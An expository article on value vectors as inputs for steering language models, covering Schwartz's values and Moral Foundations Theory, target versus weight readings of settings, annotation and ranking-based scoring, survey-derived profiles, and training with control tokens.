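# Value vectors as discrete inputs for controlling language models

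## What a value vector is and how it conditions a language model

A value vector is a short list of settings, one for each of several values, that someone gives a language model along with a request. An example is "care high, authority low, loyalty medium". The settings should change which considerations get priority in the reply, so the same question gets different advice under different vectors. Researchers have taken up the idea because developers usually train a chat model towards one set of priorities for all users, but users disagree about what good advice is.

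Suppose a person finds out that a friend is evading tax and asks a model whether to report it. With care set high and authority low, the reply might focus on what a prosecution would do to the friend's family, suggest a private talk and an amended tax return, and treat the tax office's claim as a side issue. With care set low and authority high, it might start from the duty to obey tax law, explain how to file a report, and give the friend's distress one sentence. Both replies can be accurate and well written. They give different reasons for their advice but can still reach the same verdict, since someone who cares most about harm may report the friend because tax evasion leaves a hospital short of money.

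### The reply as a conditional distribution

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text that comes before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a reply y to a request x gives the probability of the whole reply:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

So the model has a distribution over answers to the tax question, and each reply is one draw from it. Conditioning means adding an input c, which changes the distribution to p(y | x, c). The input c can be a job title, an instruction or a user's chat history; here it is the value vector.

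Suppose a model advises reporting the friend in 50% of its replies when it is given only the request. With care set high and authority low, the share might fall to 20%, and with the settings reversed, it might rise to 80%. If p(y | x, c) equals p(y | x) for every reply y and every vector c, the model ignores the vector. A change in the share shows that the vector has some effect, but not whether the effect is the right one.

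A value vector c = (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ) has k dimensions, one per value, and each entry takes one of L levels, so there are Lᵏ possible vectors. Two values with two levels each give four vectors, and six values with three levels each give 729. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, used six moral values with seven levels each, which gives 7⁶ = 117,649 possible vectors. One method they compared needed a separate prompt for each vector, so they had to use a sample of the vectors for that comparison.

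The same settings can take several forms:

| Form | Possible levels | "Care high, authority low" |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0, 1 | (1, 0) |
| Three-level | low, medium, high | (high, low) |
| Signed ordinal | −2, −1, +1, +2 | (+2, −2) |
| One-hot | one slot each for low, medium, high | (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) |

These forms are less interchangeable than the table makes them look. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, use the signed levels, and in their prompts −2 stands for "strongly rejects". A zero in the binary form may only mean that authority is not a concern. One vector asks for a reply that leaves authority out; the other asks for a reply that opposes it. The one-hot form has a different drawback, which is that it drops the order of the levels: the code for low is exactly as far from the code for high as from the code for medium, so a model has to learn from examples that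 medium lies between them. ("One-hot" also has another use in this literature. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) has one slot per moral value instead of one per level, so each one-hot vector picks out a single value.)

The numbers are also ambiguous, since each could mean how strongly the reply should express a value or how much that value counts when values conflict. Kim and colleagues use the first meaning in their formal definition. They give the model M a request x and a set of pairs (aᵢ, λᵢ), each a value and a level, and call the model steerable if the measured intensity I(y | x, aᵢ) of every value in the reply y is close to λᵢ.

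Developers can condition a language model on c by training it to respond to reserved symbols, writing the settings into the prompt as words, or altering the model's internal activations while it generates. Adams and colleagues instead use c to select among candidate replies. A network that never receives the target settings scores each candidate on each value from 0 to 1, and a separate rule picks the candidate whose scores are closest to c. If the target for care and authority is (1, 0), a reply with scores (0.9, 0.2) is at distance 0.22 and one with scores (0.3, 0.8) is at distance 1.06, so the rule picks the first. In this case, p(y | x, c) describes the model and selection rule together.

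### Schwartz's circle of ten values

The names of the dimensions mostly come from two psychological theories. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide people's choices, and that each person ranks by importance. He derives ten values from three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival of groups. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so universalism, in the last row, is also next to self-direction, in the first.

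| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
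| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

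Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing success tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement and benevolence lie far apart, while achievement and power support each other. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. He also reports that when researchers in 18 countries tested whether the list was complete by adding items for values they thought were missing, the new items grouped with the existing ten values.

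If the circle is accurate, an attitude that correlates most strongly with one value should have steadily lower correlations with the others in both directions around the circle. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism and negatively with conformity and tradition, which roughly fits this pattern.

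This means that the ten settings in a value vector are not independent. A vector can set both tradition and stimulation high, but the theory predicts that few people hold that combination, and it is hard to see what advice would honour both. Researchers can also use the oppositions to create conflicts in which neither side is wrong. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) bases its test conversations on two of them, self-direction against security and universalism against power.

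Schwartz and co-workers later divided the circle more finely. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) distinguishes 19 values and reports that each correlates differently with outside variables. Current work uses both lists, so "a Schwartz profile" may have 10 or 19 entries.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Schwartz's list covers everything people strive for, including pleasure and status. The other common source of dimensions covers only moral judgement. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) propose that people are born prepared to learn certain kinds of moral intuition, which each culture then develops or neglects. They compare this to taste, since all humans have the same few taste receptors but their cuisines differ enormously.

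Moral foundations theorists trace each foundation to a recurrent problem our ancestors faced. Care goes back to protecting vulnerable children, and fairness to gaining from partnerships without being cheated. Loyalty helped people form coalitions that held together, and authority helped them get along within a hierarchy. Sanctity, also called purity, began as a way to avoid disease. Today a much wider range of things triggers these intuitions. For example, Graham and colleagues count respect for law courts and police departments under authority, and by the same reasoning respect for a tax office belongs there too.

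The number of foundations has never been settled. Haidt has proposed liberty as a sixth, and in 2013 the theory's proponents thought their list would probably change in the coming years. Since then, a revised questionnaire has split fairness into equality (the same treatment and outcome for everyone) and proportionality (rewards according to contribution). *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* takes its six dimensions from that revision: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Adams and colleagues also use six, but theirs are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Both vectors have length six and represent moral foundations, but a fairness setting in the second has no single counterpart in the first.

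The choice of theory also determines which values a user can specify. In the tax case, Schwartz's scheme separates the welfare of the friend (benevolence) from that of everyone who depends on public money (universalism). Care covers both, so a vector that sets care high leaves the model to determine whose harm matters. A vector with entries only for care and authority doesn't set the weight of loyalty to the friend, perhaps the person's greatest worry, so that weight depends on the model's training.

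Both theories are meant to describe people, and neither can therefore be used to decide which settings to choose. Graham and colleagues say they are not trying to establish what is morally right. Evidence that questionnaires measure these values in people also does not show that a model will produce them on request.

### Four steps between a person and a score

Using a value vector for a real person takes four steps: deciding what the person values, encoding those values as settings, getting the model to act on the settings, and scoring its reply. Kim and colleagues build separate components for extracting values, steering the model and measuring the result. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) similarly divides the work into profiling, intervention and evaluation. Neither system has a separate component for encoding, though encoding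 can fail even when the other steps work.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measure a person's values with a standard 57-item questionnaire. Each item describes someone, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. Kim and colleagues study groups instead of individuals, and infer each group's profile from its answers to opinion surveys. Guessing values from demographics takes less work but assumes that members of a group think alike. Even a good questionnaire can mislead about a particular case. The person in the tax example may have scored low on authority because they answered those items with parents and priests in mind, and still have great respect for courts.

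*Encoding the answer.* Poole and Jahanbakhsh express each score relative to the respondent's own average, because Schwartz's theory concerns priorities. Someone who rates every value 6 therefore has a flat profile, not a high one. They also found that replies matched the person's profile better when the prompt named only the top two values relevant to the question, plus any relevant values to play down, than when it described all 19 values with labels running from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". Any scheme with few levels also rounds the scores, so two people who would give the friend quite different advice can end up with the same code.

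A model may not follow a value vector even when the vector is correct. Kim and colleagues found that Phi-4 (2024) and Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) hardly changed when prompts asked them to reject benevolence or universalism. A model that follows the vector at first may later stop. Liscio and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations with Qwen3-14B (2025) and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024), and found that effects that looked successful in the early turns had often faded or reversed by the end.

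Most studies use another language model to score the reply, and these judges can disagree about whether a text supports or opposes a value. Kim and colleagues had several models rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value from −10 (opposes the value) to +10 (supports it). The sign differed between models in 48% of cases. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, the rate fell to 29%. A judge might give the care-first reply in the tax example a high score for authority just because it mentions the law.

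A single "alignment" score doesn't separate these steps. Kim and colleagues' definition of steerability includes the measuring function I, so a model can fail their test because it didn't follow the setting or because the judge scored the reply incorrectly. Two errors can also cancel out, making the model appear to succeed.

### What sets it apart from its neighbours

Several other ways of shaping a model resemble a value vector, and papers do not always keep them apart.

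A persona description, such as "a retired police officer from a small town", leaves the model to work out the values from its associations with such people. It also changes things nobody asked to change, like vocabulary and assumed knowledge. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add a warning about evidence: a plausible invented persona is not a person anyone has surveyed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested a demographic version, giving the model the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity, and it did worse than naming the relevant values. I would expect no other result from that comparison—

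the score measures how well a reply matches the questionnaire profile, and only the value-based methods had access to it.

A written principle can include conditions and exceptions, as in "do not turn in a friend before you have talked to them". A setting for loyalty cannot express that condition. The labels in the dataset that Adams and colleagues adapted lose detail in the same way. Its annotators worked with rules of thumb, each joining a judgement to an action, and marked which moral foundations each rule involved. The foundations are easy to identify from a rule, but the rule cannot be recovered from its labels.

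A value vector is an input to the model, so the user can change it between one question and the next. A list of reward weights can look identical to a value vector but be used only in training. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, each annotator n has six real-valued weights wₙ, and the reward for reply i is wₙᵀφ(i), where φ(i) is a list of features of the reply. If a developer trains a model to maximise one such reward and does nothing else, the weights shape the model's parameters but are not an input to it, and a user who wants different weights needs a different model. Liscio and colleagues make the same point about fine-tuning on texts that express chosen values, which fixes the value profile at training time.

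The last confusion comes from the word "vector", which can also refer to a direction in a model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers can find directions associated with particular values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such directions for the moral foundations. Liscio and colleagues compute theirs by subtracting the average activations for texts with one value from those for texts with the opposing value, and then add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. Each entry of a value vector is a setting for a named value, such as "care" or "authority", whereas the entries of an activation direction have no names and mean nothing to a user. The two can be used together, with the setting for care determining how much of the care direction to add.

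### Steerable pluralism, and why anyone wants it

Most of this work aims to make models steerably pluralistic, a term from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes A if, given a request x and an attribute a from A, its reply M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that the reply is consistent with a or follows from it. An attribute can be a value, a school of thought or a culture. It can also be a set of several attributes, so a value vector can count as an attribute.

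They distinguish this from two other kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, so on the tax question it would set out the case for both reporting and silence. A distributionally pluralistic model reproduces the spread of opinion in some population. If 30% of people would report the friend, 30% of its answers advise reporting. Neither model gives a person advice that starts from their own priorities.

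All three oppose averaging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people compare pairs of replies, developers fit a scoring function to their choices, and the model learns to produce replies that score well. Sorensen and colleagues object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. This does little damage where people largely agree, as on factual questions, but it does more on the tax question. If 60 of 100 users want advice that starts from the law and 40 want advice that starts from the friend, a model with one style for everybody can satisfy at most 60 of them, while a model that follows a correct vector for each user could satisfy all 100.

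Errors in the four steps quickly reduce that gain. If the encoding puts each user on the right side 80% of the time and the model follows the setting 80% of the time, independently, then 68 of 100 users get what they want (64 because both steps worked, and four because two errors cancelled). If each step works 70% of the time, only 58 do, which is worse than ignoring the users' differences.

The arguments for settable models go beyond the number of users they satisfy. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model trained too firmly into one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it, and they cite evidence that many models lean towards the views of wealthy, liberal Americans. They also expect settable models to make decisions easier to trace to their source, since anyone can look up which attribute the model had to reflect. They list applications including writing assistance, mental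 health support and the simulation of debates. As for how often the need arises, Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

Sorensen and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide which attributes a model may take on, and that this is as open to dispute as which answers are reasonable. They add that broad attributes can reduce the people they stand for to stereotypes.

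Wu and Bodhwani test for stereotyping by comparing the model's distribution of answers with that of real people, with and without the condition. They check whether the condition brings the two distributions closer. Suppose that 30% of people who rate care high and authority low would report the friend, and that the model advises reporting in 50% of its replies by default. If the vector lowers the model's rate to 20%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If it lowers the rate to zero, the gap grows to 30, because the model moved in the right direction but went so far that it caricatures these people. The test requires a survey of people with the given profile, and most value vectors have no such survey. Researchers then have to define fidelity in some other way, usually by a judge's assessment of the reply.

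## Choosing the dimensions and measuring the levels

A judge can only decide whether a reply matches "care medium" if someone has defined what "medium" measures. It can mean how strongly the reply should express care (the target reading) or how much care counts when it conflicts with other values (the weight reading). Researchers use both, often without saying which, and the choice can change the advice a person gets.

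### Two readings of one number

In the example of the friend who evades tax, suppose the vector sets both care and authority to medium, or (0.5, 0.5), and there are two candidate replies. The first urges the person to report the friend now because tax law binds everyone, and adds a line of sympathy. It scores 0.3 for care and 1.0 for authority. The second suggests a private talk and leaves the rest to the friend. It scores 0.5 for care and 0.4 for authority.

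If the vector is a target, the better reply is the one whose scores are closer to it. The first reply is at distance √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54 and the second at 0.10, so the second reply, which tells the person to talk, is better. If the vector gives weights, the simplest rule is to multiply each score by its setting and add the results. The first reply gets 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.65 and the second gets 0.45, so the first reply, which tells the person to report, is better.

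If both settings are raised to high, or (1, 1), the weighted totals double to 1.3 and 0.9, and reporting still scores higher. The distances become 0.70 and 0.78, so reporting is now the better choice under the target reading too. Only the ratio between the settings matters under the weighting rule, so "both medium" means the same as "both high". One rough way to test a model whose reading is undocumented is to raise all the settings together and see whether the replies change.

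Zero also means different things under the two readings. A weight of zero on authority removes it from consideration. But Adams and colleagues, who pick the reply at the smallest distance from the vector, define a low score for authority as one that demonstrates subversion. A person who doesn't care about the tax office and enters 0 would therefore get the most defiant reply available. In their scheme, a person expresses indifference by leaving authority out of the vector, and they tested vectors with one to six values. They leave unequal weights to future work. Combining the readings would take two numbers per value, a target t and a weight w, and a distance such as Σ w(s − t)², where s is the reply's score.

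*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses its six numbers as weights. Kim and colleagues define steerability in terms of targets, but they also describe values as priorities that guide trade-offs, which would make them weights. Value questionnaires mostly measure how important a value is to someone, which may differ from how strongly they want responses to express it. Someone who puts benevolence first wants it to prevail when values conflict, but may not want help with a spreadsheet formula to express benevolence. In Kim and colleagues' steering experiments, prompts moved the scores about as much on requests unrelated to the value as on related ones, which fits a target better than a weight.

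### From three annotations to seven levels

Adams and colleagues take their levels from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a 2022 collection of morally subjective questions from the forum AskReddit and chatbots' replies to them. Three crowd workers annotated each reply. Each annotation records a rule of thumb, its moral foundations, and whether the reply agrees with the rule, disagrees with it, or does neither.

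When a rule involves a foundation, an annotation scores +1 for that foundation if the reply agrees with the rule and −1 if the reply disagrees. All other annotations score 0. The three scores add up to s, which lies between −3 and 3, and the level is (s + 3)/6.

| Sum | Level | Annotations that produce it, in any order |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | (−1, −1, −1) |
| −2 | 0.17 | (−1, −1, 0) |
| −1 | 0.33 | (−1, 0, 0) or (−1, −1, +1) |
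| 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) or (+1, −1, 0) |
| +1 | 0.67 | (+1, 0, 0) or (+1, +1, −1) |
| +2 | 0.83 | (+1, +1, 0) |
| +3 | 1 | (+1, +1, +1) |

The middle row is ambiguous. If one annotator thinks a reply respects authority, another thinks it defies authority, and the third has no rule about authority, the annotations are (+1, −1, 0) and the level is 0.5. If none of the three has a rule about authority, the annotations are (0, 0, 0) and the level is also 0.5. After the conversion, a reply that annotators disagree about can't be distinguished from one that has nothing to do with the value.

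Adams and colleagues regard the cancelling of opposite votes as an improvement in the labels. This is sensible for a single best guess at a reply's direction, because two opposite votes leave no net evidence. But it is a poor fit for a system meant to serve people who disagree, because a user's setting ought to matter most for contested replies. Keeping the variance of the votes alongside their average would distinguish split votes from unanimous zeros, since the variance of (+1, −1, 0) is 0.67 and that of (0, 0, 0) is zero.

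A single 0 can mean that the rule does not involve the foundation, that the reply is neutral towards the rule, or that the rule is irrelevant to the reply. It can also mean that an annotator overlooked something. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well language models classify texts by moral values, gives an example from the same corpus. The rule that people should be free to choose the relationships they prefer has a human label of 0 for liberty, but GPT-4o-mini (2024) marked liberty as relevant.

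The levels are also based on counts of annotators' votes, not on how strongly a reply expresses a value. In one of Adams and colleagues' examples, someone asks how to force their husband to make friends, and a reply recommends a serious conversation with him. The reply gets 0.67 for care because one annotator's rule concerned care and the reply agreed with it. If the other two annotators had also thought of rules about care that the reply agreed with, the same reply would have scored 1.

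These labels then serve as worked examples for the model that scores new replies. Its prompt describes 50 out of 100 as "neutral", so the model also learns to treat any disagreement hidden in the labels as neutrality.

### Why ranking is steadier than rating

When language models directly rate how strongly a reply supports a value, their scores have no fixed meaning. One model may give mild support a 6 where another gives it a 3, and rewording the prompt can shift both scores. Models that use the scale differently may still agree on which of two replies supports the value more.

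Kim and colleagues compared rating with ranking on six measures, including the sign flips already described, using the scale from −10 to +10. They took their human labels from ValueNet, a dataset of social scenarios annotated for Schwartz's values.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap between highest and lowest model, in points | 7.1 | 2.8 |
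| Share of sign flips between models | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change after rewording the prompt, in points | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Variances of 12.6 and 2.1 correspond to standard deviations of 3.5 and 1.4 points. Agreement with people improved much less than agreement between models, so some of the noise that ranking removes did little harm to accuracy. Models that agree with each other can still share a mistake. A sign-flip rate of 29% is high for a judgment as basic as whether a text supports or opposes a value.

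A ranking only gives an order, so Kim and colleagues need a way to turn many rankings into scores. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which assigns each text i a latent score θᵢ and treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the top text, then the next from those that remain, and so on. For texts in the order 1, 2, …, k, the probability of the ranking is

P = ∏ⱼ exp(θⱼ) / [exp(θⱼ) + exp(θⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(θₖ)], with j running from 1 to k.

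If two texts have latent scores of 1 and 0, the chance of ranking the first higher is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72/3.72, or 73%. With a gap of 2, the chance is 88%. If a third text with a score of −1 is added to the first two, the chance of ranking them in the order 1, 0, −1 is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. Only the gaps between scores affect these chances, so scores of 6 and 5 also give 73%.

The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the observed rankings most probable. If judges put one text above another in 73% of comparisons, the best estimate of the gap between their scores is about 1. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted scores are then close together, which Kim and colleagues argue is correct because such cycles mostly arise among texts of similar intensity.

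They built a database this way for 32 values, with up to 10,000 texts for each. Five models from 2024 and 2025, among them Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, compared each text with 30 others drawn at random, one at a time. Seven models then checked whether the resulting fitted scores were plausible. If at least two flagged a score, people reviewed it, and the final score was the average of the fitted score and the reviewers' score.

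To score a new reply, a judge model, Gemma 3 27B (2025), ranks it together with five texts from the database, one from each fifth of the scale. The judge does this three times with different texts. The database texts' scores stay fixed while the reply's score is estimated. Suppose the five texts have scores of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 for authority, and the judge always places the reply about the tax evader between the last two. The most probable score for the reply is then about 6, before a final adjustment to the scale. Scores from three rankings were within one point of those from a much longer procedure.

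Kim and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate texts on the same scale. The database scores differed from these people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. When people compared two texts, they agreed with the database's order 85.3% of the time. The two texts' scores were 6.4 points apart on average when people agreed with the order and 2.8 points apart when they didn't, so most disagreements were about texts with similar scores.

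Ranking still leaves scores in the middle ambiguous. The judge is instructed to rank an unrelated text above one that opposes the value, so unrelated texts end up between the opposing and supporting ones. A text that supports the value in one sentence and opposes it in the next will probably end up there too. A score of zero isn't neutral by definition either, because the scaling puts zero at the average of the texts for that value. Kim and colleagues tried to include equal numbers of supporting and opposing texts, but the average can still differ from neutral when one side is more extreme.

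### Cutting the scale into levels

A score of 6.02 is too precise for a vector with only a few levels, so the scale has to be divided into bins. Kim and colleagues use four bins. They draw three texts from the relevant bin and show them to a model as things the user has said or agreed with.

| Level | Scores |
|---|---|
| −2 | −10 to −7 |
| −1 | above −7, up to −3 |
| +1 | above 3, up to 7 |
| +2 | above 7, up to 10 |

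Scores between −3 and 3 belong to no bin, which leaves this scheme without a setting for "medium".

At the edge of a bin, a tiny difference in score changes the level. A text scoring 6.9 gets +1, the same level as one scoring 3.1, while a text scoring 7.1 gets +2. One of Kim and colleagues' examples of +2 for fairness, about defeating racism for the good of the country, scores 7.1. The evaluator's scores differ from human ratings by an average of 1.4 points, so many texts that close to an edge could have received either level. (The paper's appendix draws the edges slightly differently, so that a text at exactly 7 has no level.) When people sorted texts into six ordered bands, they chose the same band as the evaluator 60.8% of the time, and the same or a neighbouring one 86.7% of the time.

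Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing texts on which the models and the human raters agree. Another option is to use only texts from the middle of each bin, which means discarding many. Neither method helps when encoding a person, who has to be included even if their score falls near the edge of a bin.

The extreme levels can also seem mismatched. For benevolence, failing to help an old lady up scores −7.5 and falls in the −2 bin, while rescuing people from concentration camps scores +8.5 and falls in the +2 bin. Few people would call these equal and opposite. Each score reflects a text's position among the others in the database, so if the database contained more cruelty, the first score would be closer to the centre.

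### Reading a vector off survey answers

The same scoring can turn a group's survey answers into a vector. Kim and colleagues did this for 22 demographic groups in OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice opinion questions that includes the share of each group that chose each answer. They used 5% of the data to build the vectors and kept the rest for testing.

Suppose one question asks whether people should report tax fraud they know about. In some group, 70% say yes, which scores +6 for authority, and 30% say no, which scores −4. The group's expected intensity is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.0. The procedure multiplies that intensity by a measure of how closely the answers relate to authority, so that a question about taxes counts for more than one about diet. It then averages over all the questions and rescales the result.

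Averaging people has the same drawback as averaging annotators. A group that splits evenly between an answer at +6 and one at −6 gets zero, and so does a group that unanimously picks an answer at zero. A group's setting also depends on how the scores are rescaled. One version compares a group's values with each other, another compares the groups on a single value, and a third mixes a group's relative score with its percentile rank. With the second and third, adding another group to the table can change a group's setting for authority.

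The test was to predict each group's most common answer to the remaining questions. The baseline was a prompt that named only the group. Replacing it with the value profile raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B (2025) from 56.6% to 59.1%, that of Phi-4 (2024) from 51.2% to 55.7%, and that of GLM-4-32B (2025) from 56.8% to 59.1%. The effect varied widely by type of group, and for both Phi-4 and GLM-4 the profile helped most where the group label had been least accurate. With Phi-4, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups and from 42.8% to 52.5% for racial groups, but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% for regions and from 55.3% to 52.5% for income groups. With GLM-4, the label was more accurate than the profile for region, education, ideology and party.

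The comparison also favors the profile because only the profile contains information from the group's actual answers. Part of the gain may come simply from including some of the survey answers, in which case pasting a few of them into the prompt might work just as well. Kim and colleagues compare the profile with the label and with Modular Pluralism, a system that uses several separately trained models and scored far lower, but neither comparison shows how much the vector format itself contributes.

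*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons not to rely on a model's answers to a value questionnaire, either to find its default levels or to check whether a vector has taken effect. The study tested 17 models, including Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), with questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations. Reversing the order of the answer options should not change a model's answers, but Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) kept 19% on the sexism scale.

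They then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in ordinary tasks. For moral foundations, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. The correlations were weak or negative, so a model that scores high on respect for authority in a questionnaire may give advice that shows little of it. The answers are not random, since Jung and colleagues found the expected relations between the questionnaires, including a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism scores. But the answers are a poor guide to what the model will do. These results are not a reason to stop giving such questionnaires to people, for whom psychologists designed and validated them.

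### Overlapping values and uneven steps

Values listed as separate dimensions can overlap. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark which values each questionnaire item relates to. It assigned more than one value to 4 of the 30 items in a standard moral foundations questionnaire and to 17 of the 40 items in a questionnaire for Schwartz's ten values. For example, it assigned an item on fair treatment as the first principle of lawmaking to both fairness and authority, and one about being curious to both self-direction and stimulation. These are a model's judgements, but they suggest that the values in a longer list are harder to distinguish.

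Under the target reading, overlapping dimensions can change which reply is closest to the target. Suppose reply A misses the target for care by 0.4 and reply B misses the target for authority by 0.5, and both are otherwise perfect. Reply A is closer. If the vector also includes benevolence, with the same scores and targets as care, reply A's distance grows to √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 and reply B becomes the closer one. Care now counts double, though nobody chose to give it that weight. This is easy to do by accident with Kim and colleagues' database, which contains care as a moral foundation, benevolence as a Schwartz value and beneficence as a duty. They accept some overlap so that the dimensions are ones people can understand.

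But overlap between values is useful to a judge. On a set of Reddit comments, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini labelled moral foundations better when one prompt asked about all of them than when each had its own prompt. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Giving the model its earlier labels for the other foundations produced a similar gain, so the labels evidently carry information about each other. Adams and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both score each value in a separate prompt, so their judges don't use this information. However, a judge that scores values together may give care and fairness similar scores even when a reply separates them as requested.

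Even for a single value, the levels are ordered but have no common step size. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, going from 0.67 to 0.83 takes one more net vote, regardless of how much the reply changes. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, the midpoints of the four bins are −8.5, −5, 5 and 8.5. Moving from +1 to +2 therefore covers 3.5 points, while moving from −1 to +1 covers 10, nearly three times as far, although the difference between the codes is only twice as large.

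Scores for different values have no common unit. Kim and colleagues fit the scores for each value separately and stretch them so that the most extreme text sits at the end of the scale. They warn that the results are not comparable between values. A +2 for care means strong support relative to the texts about care, and a +1 for authority means mild support relative to a different set of texts. The target reading still works as long as each value has its own measure, but the weight reading fails because it requires comparing values, for example to determine whether care at +2 outweighs authority at +1 when the person has to decide whether to report the friend.

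## Training a model to follow value tokens

Scores for different values have no common unit, but they can still serve as training labels, because a label only has to sort texts on one value. The developer attaches the label to each text as a control token, which is a reserved symbol or fixed string whose effect the model learns in training. For a single value, the procedure is:

1. Score every training text for the value, with a judge model or human annotators.
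2. Cut the scores into levels, such as low, medium and high.
3. Put the token for its level in front of each text.
4. Train the model on next-token prediction, as in ordinary training.
5. At use, supply the token for the level the user wants and let the model write the reply.

In the tax example, a training reply that urges the person to report the friend might come with the token for authority high, and one that suggests a private talk with the token for authority low. The loss for a reply y with token c is

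L = −[log p(y₁ | x, c) + log p(y₂ | x, c, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) + …]

This is the usual loss with c added to the context. A new token, such as the one for "authority", starts as an arbitrary list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers because the label helps predict the words that follow it. The model receives no written definition of "authority".

### Labels that came with the text

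Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) avoided the scoring step in *CTRL* by using labels that the text already had. They trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text and marked each passage with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a horror-story forum or Amazon reviews. When they gave the model the opening "A knife", it wrote about a stabbing under the horror code, and about cutting up meat under the review code, where it also included a rating of 4.0.

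The ratings are the closest thing in CTRL to the levels of a value. Customers had already supplied them as stars on their reviews. After the review code and a rating of 5.0, the model wrote a positive review of a hair product, and after a rating of 1.0 it wrote a complaint about a flimsy case. Keskar and colleagues also left the web address in front of many pages, so addresses became codes too. Given an invented news address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush when the address contained 2007, Obama when it contained 2014 and Trump when it contained 2018. These effects came from what usually followed such addresses in the training data, without anyone defining them.

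Keskar and colleagues mostly present samples, which don't show how often the model follows a code. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reports that when CTRL had to continue neutral openings in a positive tone, 62% of its continuations were positive, compared with 50% for GPT-2 (2019) without any control. After negative openings, 19% of CTRL's continuations were positive. The surrounding text therefore often affected the tone more than the code did.

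### Why the model imitates the label instead of maximising the value

The effect of a control token follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that the replies in the training data follow the distribution p(y | x), and that the judge gives reply y the label c with probability p(c | x, y). The probability of getting both the reply and the label is then p(y | x) p(c | x, y). It is also p(c | x) p(y | x, c), since one can take the label first and the reply second. Setting the two equal gives

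p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every reply, so p(y | x, c) is proportional to p(y | x) p(c | x, y). The next-token loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the training replies labeled c, so a model that learns its training data well comes close to this formula.

Take a request with only two possible replies, A and B, where B expresses more care.

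| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance of the label "high" | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Probability given "high" | 37% | 63% |
| Probability given "high", with 10% of labels flipped | 45% | 55% |

A model that maximised the chance of earning "high" would always give B. The model conditioned on "high" still gives A in 37% of cases, because A was common in the data and sometimes earned that label. Conditioned on "low", the model gives B in 10% of cases, so switching from "low" to "high" raises the share of B from 10% to 63%. Neither token can make the model give a reply that had zero probability before conditioning.

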